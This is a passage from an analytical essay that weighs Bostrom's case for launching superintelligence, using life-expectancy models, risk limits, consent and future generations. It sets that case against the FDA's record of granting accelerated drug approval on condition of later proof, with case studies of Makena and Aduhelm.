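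Bostrom limits the argument to the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether the world is a computer simulation.

### The simple model

The simplest version of Bostrom's argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People worldwide live to about 73 on average and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, people would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, roughly 0.07% a year, they would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

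Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success would bring only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 33%.

These limits are break-even points. In an online reply to critics, Bostrom said he meant 97% as the level up to which launching increases life expectancy, not as an acceptable risk. The figure also compares launching now with never launching, a choice few people face or want, so it doesn't answer someone who wants to wait ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a global ban on advanced AI in a 2025 book, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom's own reading of them.

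The simple model also gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the coming year. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although the bet breaks even in the simple model. His later models therefore give extra years a diminishing value, using estimates from health economics. But with his middle estimate, the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, so a person should still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. The 97% limit falls only to about 93%. Most people would probably refuse the 40% bet as well, which suggests the correction is too small.

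### If the medicine never arrives

In the simple model, anyone who survives the launch gets the medicine. That is a large assumption, and it is easy to relax. (The calculation that follows is not Bostrom's.) Let p be the probability that the promised medicine arrives if humanity survives, and suppose that people otherwise live their usual 40 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × (1,400p + 40(1 − p)) > 40.

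The table shows the highest risk of extinction that passes this test. The third column discounts later years of life by 3% a year, Bostrom's middle rate. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. In the last column, the medicine brings 60 years instead of 1,400, without discounting.

| Chance that the medicine arrives | Limit for 1,400 years | Limit for 1,400 years, discounted | Limit for 60 years |
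|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

If every future year counts equally, Bostrom's argument holds even for people who are very sceptical about the medicine. Someone who gave it only a 10% chance would still gain from a launch with a 77% risk of killing everyone, because the potential benefit is so large. If later years count for less, the highest risk worth accepting for the same person is 7%. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to care less about later years, though many people do. Bostrom also expects life to get better, and if it became twice as good, the 44% in the table would rise to 72%.

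The conclusion therefore depends on thin evidence for the benefit. The 1,400-year figure combines a real death rate with the assumption that superintelligence could give everybody that rate. Nobody has reversed ageing in a human. The trials of AI-discovered drugs in the previous section involved much weaker systems, so they provide little evidence about p either way. Two informed people might put p at 50% and 1%, which would make the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe 94% and 25% respectively.

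The risk x is no easier to estimate. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who specialises in risk, points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that experts make mistakes, and that for everyone else the possibility of such a mistake may be a dominant part of the risk. He gives the example of a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, the man can sensibly refuse. People should be less willing to treat an estimate as knowledge when the stakes are higher.

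The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) similarly argues that if an aeroplane engine may have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off and discover the defect in the air. Bostrom would answer that people die during a delay to AI, whereas the passengers can wait safely at the airport. On that view, how long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes AI.

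### When to launch

Bostrom's timing models deal with this directly. He supposes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His formula for the best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[x₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here x₀ is the risk if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which the risk declines (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

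| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk at launch after any wait | 69% | 19% | 3% |

The formula weighs the risk removed by waiting against the deaths that occur in the meantime. When the risk has fallen to 19% and is declining by 10% a year, another year of waiting would lower it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them, or about 2% of the population, would have lived to enjoy a successful launch. The gain and the loss are about equal, so there is no reason to wait any longer. When safety research is slow, waiting achieves little, and it is best to launch even at a very high risk. When research is fast,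 it soon removes most of the risk, so the longest waits come when research moves at an intermediate pace.

The results also depend on the benefit. If the medicine has only a 1% chance of arriving, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes about 22 years. Discounting at 3% a year makes it about 11 years.

Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and models this as 2.5% of them dying every year, starting now. The world's current death rate is only about 0.8% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people die late in life. At that rate, and with the risk falling by 10% a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk was down to about 6%, rather than 19%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction shrinks over time, but it still supports longer waits than his tables do.

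In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers could examine the real system and use its abilities in their work. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, then slow down once the easy problems were solved. The best pause in this model is often a few months or a few years. It can even make sense to speed up the years before AGI to reach the windfall sooner. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be built quickly and then deployed slowly.

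Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail and a safe one tends to pass. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and later after failures. He says such tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

The weak point of Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause is the pause, because competition gives each developer a reason to skip it, while hurrying is easy. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead taking extra precautions, but he estimates the current lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but he worries that it might push development into the military or to less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. These worries are reasonable, but they are also forecasts and need as much evidence as forecasts about the dangers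 of AI. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

Companies promise prosperity from AI as well as health. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that he published in a journal the following year, compares how much risk each of these would justify. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of ending humanity. Society should keep using it until

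value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000, about 6 times the average annual consumption of around $40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and being alive to spend it matters more.

If the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should use the AI until the multiple has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often assume *log utility*, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Then consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is about one in three. With a *risk aversion* of 2, another common assumption, extra money loses its value faster, so consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four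 and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5. The multiple is already 6, so society should not start, even with log utility. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", but the comparison matters because a change from 1% to 2%, which nobody could measure, can reduce the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero.

Longer life changes this result much more than wealth does. In a second model, Jones considers a single risk of extinction when society adopts AI. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much well-being money can bring. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra consumption adds less and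 less to a person's life, but a second century of healthy life may be as good as the first. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are about whether people are alive.

Anyone who wants to justify a substantial risk of extinction therefore has to rely on promised medical benefits, because promised economic growth justifies very little risk, at least for people who are already comfortable. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. By his formula with a risk aversion of 2, the average American should not start when the yearly risk is 2%, while someone who consumes half as much should accept a total risk of about 10% under the same conditions.

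### Longer lives by other means

People might also get longer lives without superintelligence, in which case launching it would add fewer years. Suppose ordinary science has a 10% chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years. Life expectancy without a launch is then 176 years instead of 40, and the limit in the simple model falls from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, the limit falls to 49%.

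Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer, because most people could expect to live that long. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, since new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. But he examines it only as a variation on his main models and does not estimate its probability. The specialised AI tools that Hassabis hopes will cure diseases could raise that probability without anyone launching a superintelligence. Funding ageing research would reduce what people now alive would lose by waiting, which a pause alone would not do.

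### Future generations

Counting only people now alive greatly affects the answer. A 50-year delay would deprive most of today's adults of their chance at a much longer life. It would barely affect people who would be born in later centuries, but extinction would prevent them from ever being born. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

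People now alive may also care about what happens after they die. In the table's case where the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%, but the average living person would lose about a tenth of their expected years. Many parents would probably accept that loss for their children and grandchildren.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and putting off the question of future generations. Bostrom has replied to similar critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that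 governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future, which is true, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. This result assumes that society must either adopt AI now or never adopt it. If society can wait and adopt a safer version, later generations will still live longer.

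The models also don't distinguish between many deaths and the end of humanity. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk represent the fraction of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, and the second is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Jones notes the same limitation and says that accounting for it could lead to lower limits.

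### Who gains and who dies

People's interests in the launch date conflict because some have far less than the average of 40 years left to live. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, while an 80-year-old with heart failure cannot. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time left. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, he argues that it should favour an earlier launch.

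Bostrom disagrees with the objection that people who have lived to 70 have had a full life, so the young have a stronger claim to safety. He thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients valued their time highly even when ill, which is good evidence against the idea that life after 70 is worth little.

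Bostrom's argument about poverty is weaker because it assumes that poor people would get the treatment. He leaves aside how countries and individuals might share the gains. If only a tenth of people could get the treatment, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, the same as if everyone had a 10% chance of getting it, and the limit would again be 77%. But the average does not show that the other nine tenths would face the full risk of death and gain no extra years.

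### Harming people and failing to help them

Some opponents of AI regulation go further than Bostrom and say that anyone who delays a cure harms the patients who die waiting. They compare the regulator to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Others reply that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure harms no one, because the disease is what kills the patients.

The gunman comparison is the better of the two, since a regulator does stop other people from acting. But it works only because the surgeon endangers nobody except the patient. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping it would protect them. The patient would still lose a chance to live, and the regulator should count that loss. Causing it would not make the regulator a murderer, though Andreessen's manifesto implies that it would.

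Bostrom usually describes deaths during a delay as a cost, not a harm. He also told critics that killing a random part of humanity might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. But this distinction between doing and allowing doesn't support the developers' case for launching. A company that launches a system that kills people has harmed them, while a government that delays the launch has at most withheld a possible rescue from people who die of disease. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should want more caution than the models support.

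### Consent

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whose lives a company would risk by launching superintelligence. Häggström points out that Bostrom does not mention consent, and calls this omission "shockingly elitist". He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that what people say they want may differ from what would be best for them personally, because they may care about their grandchildren or future generations, hold different beliefs about the risk, or misunderstand their own interests. But surgeons do not operate on an adult who refuses, even when surgery would be best for that person.

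*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The longer lives in Bostrom's argument are a much larger benefit than five minutes, so the example doesn't refute his calculation, but it does show that permission matters even when the odds are known.

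Häggström accepts that the medical standard of informed consent does not suit decisions that affect the whole planet, because if every person had a veto, almost no large engineering project could go ahead. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. For superintelligence, he thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

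Agreeing on a single limit would not be enough either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström notes that if a company applied such a limit to each new model separately, the total risk would soon exceed it. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of extinction would be just over half. Häggström wants developers to show before each release that the risk is small.

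A majority vote would still leave a minority facing a risk they had rejected. Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can give way if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits each person who bears it. Road traffic is a plausible example, because drivers endanger one another but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. On Bostrom's assumptions, superintelligence might also meet this condition, since everyone would face the danger and get the longer life.

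In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) suggests first identifying who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. With superintelligence, everyone bears the risk, while a few executives and officials decide. Bostrom acknowledges that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. The rest of humanity would have only a prediction that the medicine will exist and that they will be able to get it. Meeting Hansson's condition would require a developer, before the launch, to secure access to the medicine for the people who bear the risk, including those who could never pay for it.

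## Drugs approved early on condition of later proof

Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal process for approving drugs that look promising and requiring proof of their benefits afterwards. The record of these approvals shows how often the promised benefits turned out to be real, how long the proof took, and what happened to drugs that failed.

### How sellers came to have to prove a benefit

From 1938, US companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but they did not have to show that it worked until after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide to it. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA scientist, refused to accept that it was safe,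 but about 20,000 Americans took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial.

President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. According to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked for the use on its label, as well as evidence that it was safe. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas the 1938 law had let them start if the agency failed to object in time.

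Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the new rule on effectiveness would not have stopped it. According to an FDA history page, the reasoning behind the rule was that "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". An ineffective drug still has side effects, and patients who take it may miss out on one that works.

Congress also told the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 were effective. By 1984 the agency had reviewed about 3,400 products and judged roughly 1,050 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades, so ordinary use had not been enough to show which drugs worked.

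AIDS made the harm of waiting for proof much more visible. In the 1980s most patients died within a few years of diagnosis, while trials that measured survival could take just as long. Activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency created *accelerated approval*, which allowed it to approve HIV drugs based on increases in patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys.

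### How accelerated approval works

Accelerated approval is for serious diseases with few good treatments. A company first runs a trial with a surrogate endpoint. For cancer drugs this is often the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink) or progression-free survival (how long patients live without their cancer getting worse). If the FDA judges that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, the company can start selling the drug. It must then run a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA converts the accelerated approval into a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw the drug if it fails.

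*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a change in a good surrogate must predict how treatment will change the outcome that matters, so correlation with survival is not enough. Lowering LDL cholesterol meets this standard for heart disease, and the FDA therefore accepts it as grounds for regular approval. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that have not yet met the standard.

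The cancer drug Avastin shows how a surrogate measure can mislead. In 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it improved progression-free survival. Four later trials did not show that patients on the drug lived longer, partly because the treatment killed some of them. The FDA withdrew Avastin's approval for breast cancer in 2011, after its maker appealed.

An example with invented numbers shows why the later trial matters. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 10% work, and the surrogate test passes 90% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't.

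| | Candidates | Pass the surrogate test | Fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that work | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Drugs that don't work | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 730 |

The FDA would approve 270 drugs, and only a third would work. The test is fairly good, but useless candidates so outnumber useful ones that even a modest error rate lets many through. If half the candidates worked, as might happen if AI improves drug design as much as Amodei told regulators to expect, 82% of the approved drugs would work. But regulators would need results from later trials to know that the candidates had improved.

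Suppose all 270 drugs go through a confirmatory trial that passes 90% of those that work and 2.5% of those that don't. About 85 drugs remain, and 95% of them work. Until the results arrive, patients take all 270. If each drug has 1,000 users a year, 90,000 people a year take a drug that works and 180,000 take one that doesn't. Early approval could still be worthwhile if the working drugs help enough, but each year the trials are late adds another 180,000 people who gain nothing.

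### How often cancer drugs kept their promise

About 85% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs, according to Fortune (2024). *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) uses public data to track what happened after these drugs were approved. The FDA granted 129 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting a drug once for each cancer it was approved to treat. More than five years of follow-up were available for the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. The study counted a clinical benefit only if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

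Of the 46 approvals, 20 (43%) met that standard, but the FDA converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. The breakdown below combines the study's totals with details about the 29 conversions from *Study* (Hayes, 2024), a news report on the research.

| Outcome by mid-2023 | Number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Regular approval, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
| Regular approval, with longer survival only | 7 |
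| Regular approval, with better quality of life only | 6 |
| Regular approval, with neither shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still waiting, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

Some of the other 57% of these drugs may work. Seven approvals were still undecided, and trials can miss a real survival benefit because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer gets worse. But a benefit that nobody has shown after five years is still only promised, and for nine of these approvals the FDA stopped requiring proof under the programme.

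In many cases the FDA accepted a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Liu and colleagues looked at all 48 approvals that the agency had converted by mid-2023. Overall survival supported 19 of them, progression-free survival supported 21, and response rates supported seven. The FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. The standard seems to have slipped. Hayes reports that no conversion from 2013 to 2020 relied on response rates, compared with seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it then finds it harder to get further trials finished or to remove the drug.

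The confirmatory trial may not study the same kind of patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions to regular approval, the new approval covered a different use from the original, often an earlier stage of treatment. Patients at that stage may be easier to recruit, but a drug that helps them may not help the sicker people who received it first.

Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the study period. Even 3.6 years is long for people with advanced cancer, many of whom will take the drug and die before anyone knows whether it works.

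*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 early cancer drug approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval, and found that the drugs with the greatest benefit tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest. Large effects are easier to prove, and a company with a very good drug has a strong incentive to finish quickly. Doctors should therefore trust a drug less when its confirmatory trial is late.

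Drugs for diseases other than cancer have done better, judging by the FDA's own decisions. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 approvals from 1992 to 2018. The FDA converted three quarters of them to full approval, and patients got these drugs about four and a half years sooner than they otherwise would have. But one in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the agency's requirements, and one drug that lacked evidence of effectiveness stayed on sale for more than 11 years.

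### What early access gained and what it cost

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the costs and benefits for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They combined trial results with insurance records for 90 accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 179,000 Medicare patients took these drugs before the FDA made its final decision on them. The team estimated that early access gave these patients 76,000 extra years of life in total, or about five months each.

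The benefit was large but very unevenly spread. Three approvals, for immunotherapy or chemotherapy drugs against melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the extra years of life. Another 41 approvals added none, and four appear to have shortened patients' lives. Nearly half the patients took drugs with no survival benefit. The true benefit may be larger, because the estimate leaves out improvements in quality of life and generally counts drugs without survival data as adding no time.

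Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on early access, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was $26,000 for melanoma, which is low by the standards of US medicine. For breast cancer it was $4.5 million, even though three of the six breast cancer approvals extended survival. The FDA took an average of 16 months to settle the status of those three, and 36 months for the others. Most early patients therefore took the drugs that didn't extend life, and the average gain was less than three weeks.

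This pattern reduces the value of accelerated approval in general. A very good drug quickly earns regular approval, so its early access period is short, while a poor one can stay in that period for years. About 17% of the Medicare patients took drugs for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew, and 26% did in 2020.

Patients also bore the side effects. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that harms often become clear before benefits do, because proving a modest improvement in survival takes more time and more patients. A trial has a safety board that can stop it early, but no such board monitors people who get the same drug from their own doctor.

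### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely. In the main trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The timing of birth was a stand-in for what mattered most, whether fewer babies died or became disabled.

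Pharmacies had been mixing the same hormone to order for about $10 to $20 a dose. KV Pharmaceutical, which then owned Makena, launched it at $1,500 a dose but cut the price after protests. Insurers and patients were paying much more for a benefit that the company still had to confirm.

The confirmatory trial took until 2019. Most of its roughly 1,700 participants were outside the United States, because American doctors were already using the drug and few women there wanted to risk getting a placebo. This time 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no healthier. Early approval had made the drug harder to test, and it also let the drug's defenders dispute the result by arguing that the trial had enrolled too few of the high-risk American women whom the drug might help.

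The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. Its new owner, Covis, contested the decision, and the hearing did not take place until October 2022. A panel of outside experts then voted 14 to 1 to remove the drug, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. In April 2023 the agency withdrew it immediately and, according to BioPharma Dive, refused the company's request for a delay. Fortune (2023) listed blood clots, depression and allergic reactions among its possible side effects. It also reported that the FDA had never before forced a company to remove a drug with accelerated approval. (With Avastin, the agency had revoked only one of several uses.)

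The company formally bore the burden of proof throughout, but Makena stayed on sale for eight years before the trial result and nearly four years after it. Each delay let the company keep selling the drug, and pregnant women continued to take it after it had failed its trial. When a product stays on the market until the regulator finishes removing it, the seller has little reason to hurry, regardless of who bears the burden of proof.

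### Aduhelm

Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is an odder case because the trials of its actual benefit came before its accelerated approval. The drug clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brains of people with the disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials after an early analysis predicted that both would fail. Later data from one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

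The FDA's outside advisers voted against approving the drug in November 2020. In June 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval anyway, reasoning that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. A surrogate such as plaque removal is useful when nobody yet has results on the outcome that matters. The FDA already had results on that outcome, but it considered them too weak for regular approval and relied on the surrogate instead. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, a congressional investigation later raised the possibility that accelerated approval had served as a "work-around".

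Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for Aduhelm. Medicare raised its premiums for 2022 partly in case it had to cover the drug, so millions of people who would never take it paid more. In trials, about four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, though many had no symptoms. Medicare then decided to cover Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials, in effect demanding the evidence that the regulator had agreed to wait for. Very few people ended up taking the drug.

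Biogen had until 2030 to finish its confirmatory trial. In January 2024 it abandoned Aduhelm and stopped the trial, saying it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments. A company has to meet the condition of an approval only if it wants to keep the approval, so the FDA could not make Biogen finish the trial, and researchers will probably never know whether Aduhelm worked.

Leqembi, another drug that clears amyloid plaques, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval six months later, after a large trial found that it slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months. The difference was small in absolute terms, but it gives some support to the FDA's decision to use amyloid as a surrogate. The result doesn't show that Aduhelm helped anyone, and Leqembi's quick confirmation makes it harder to argue that Biogen needed nine years.

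### The patients who die waiting

The cases so far are drugs that the FDA approved too readily. Other critics argue that the agency does far more harm by approving good drugs too slowly. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that officials suffer less for delaying a good drug than for approving a bad one, because the patients who die waiting end up in the "invisible graveyard".

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 amendments. He found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after the amendments, with little sign that the law had kept out many useless ones. He concluded that the law had done patients more harm than good. Around the same time, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs often reached British patients years earlier, a delay he called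 the "drug lag". Some of those drugs treated heart disease, a leading cause of death, so even a short delay could have led to many deaths.

Both findings are serious, but neither is enough to decide how strict the law should be. Research productivity in the drug industry also fell in Britain during the 1960s, though by less than in America, so the amendments probably caused only part of the decline that Peltzman measured. The FDA's later review found that almost a third of the older products it examined were ineffective, which suggests that the market had been worse at removing ineffective drugs than he thought. Getting drugs first also sometimes harmed British patients. Practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in Britain in 1970 and never reached the US market, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later.

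The drug lag argument is strongest for diseases that kill quickly and have no good treatment, and Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to work out how much looser the standard should be for them. (Leah Isakov joined them for a version in an economics journal in 2019.) By convention, a trial must be strict enough that a drug with no effect would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A stricter limit keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones. Their method, *Bayesian decision analysis*, starts with an estimate of how likely the drug is to work, and then chooses the limit that minimises

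expected harm = (chance of approving a useless drug × harm it does) + (chance of rejecting a good drug × harm of going without it).

For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was 27.9%, more than ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found even 2.5% too lenient. Their analysis supports a standard that depends on how bad the disease is, rather than the general claim that the FDA is too cautious.

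The answer also depends heavily on how many candidates work. The following calculation is not from the paper. A trial large enough to detect a good drug 90% of the time at the usual limit would detect one 99.6% of the time if the limit were loosened to 27.9%. If 500 of 1,000 candidates work, the looser limit approves 48 more good drugs and 127 more useless ones. That is worthwhile if missing a good drug is at least 2.6 times as bad as approving a useless one, which is easy to believe for pancreatic cancer. But if only 100 of the 1,000 work, it approves about 10 more good drugs and 229 more useless ones, so missing a good drug would have to be 24 times as bad.

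People who want looser standards also have a strong reason to want prompt confirmatory trials. A mistaken approval does less harm the sooner someone corrects it, so a regulator who can count on quick, reliable follow-up can take more chances at the start. The early HIV drugs are the best example of early approval with later proof working. Another is imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia. Merck estimates that accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Medicare wasted money on drugs that failed, but these approvals also prevented more deaths than a rule requiring full proof before any sale would have.

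### Stricter conditions since 2022

By 2022, many companies were not meeting the conditions of accelerated approval. Government inspectors found that 104 drugs approved this way still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of them had missed their original deadlines. Some companies had not enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*.

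In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and set conditions for the trial, such as a target completion date. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail.

Starting the trial before approval addresses the recruitment problem that Makena had, because patients are much easier to recruit when they cannot yet get the drug any other way. It also means the company has already spent money on the evidence by the time the drug is approved. In draft guidance from January 2025, which RAPS describes, the FDA said it would generally count a trial as under way only if it had begun enrolling patients, had a reasonable completion date, and was progressing fast enough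 to meet it. The agency also wants drug labels to say that the benefit is still uncertain.

Enforcement appears to have improved. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that companies or the FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then. Most of these withdrawals were voluntary, and the trend began before the new law. The clearest test of the new powers is Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose maker fought its removal. The FDA took seven months to withdraw it, compared with 30 months for Makena.

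But the FDA can still choose not to enforce the conditions, and patients may not want it to. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, costs $3.2 million per patient and received accelerated approval in 2023. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA still gave it regular approval for patients who could walk, partly because families valued gains on secondary measures such as how fast a child could stand up. In 2025, after several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the company stop shipping the drug. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for children who could walk. It is much harder to withdraw a product that people already have and are counting on than to refuse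 approval in the first place.

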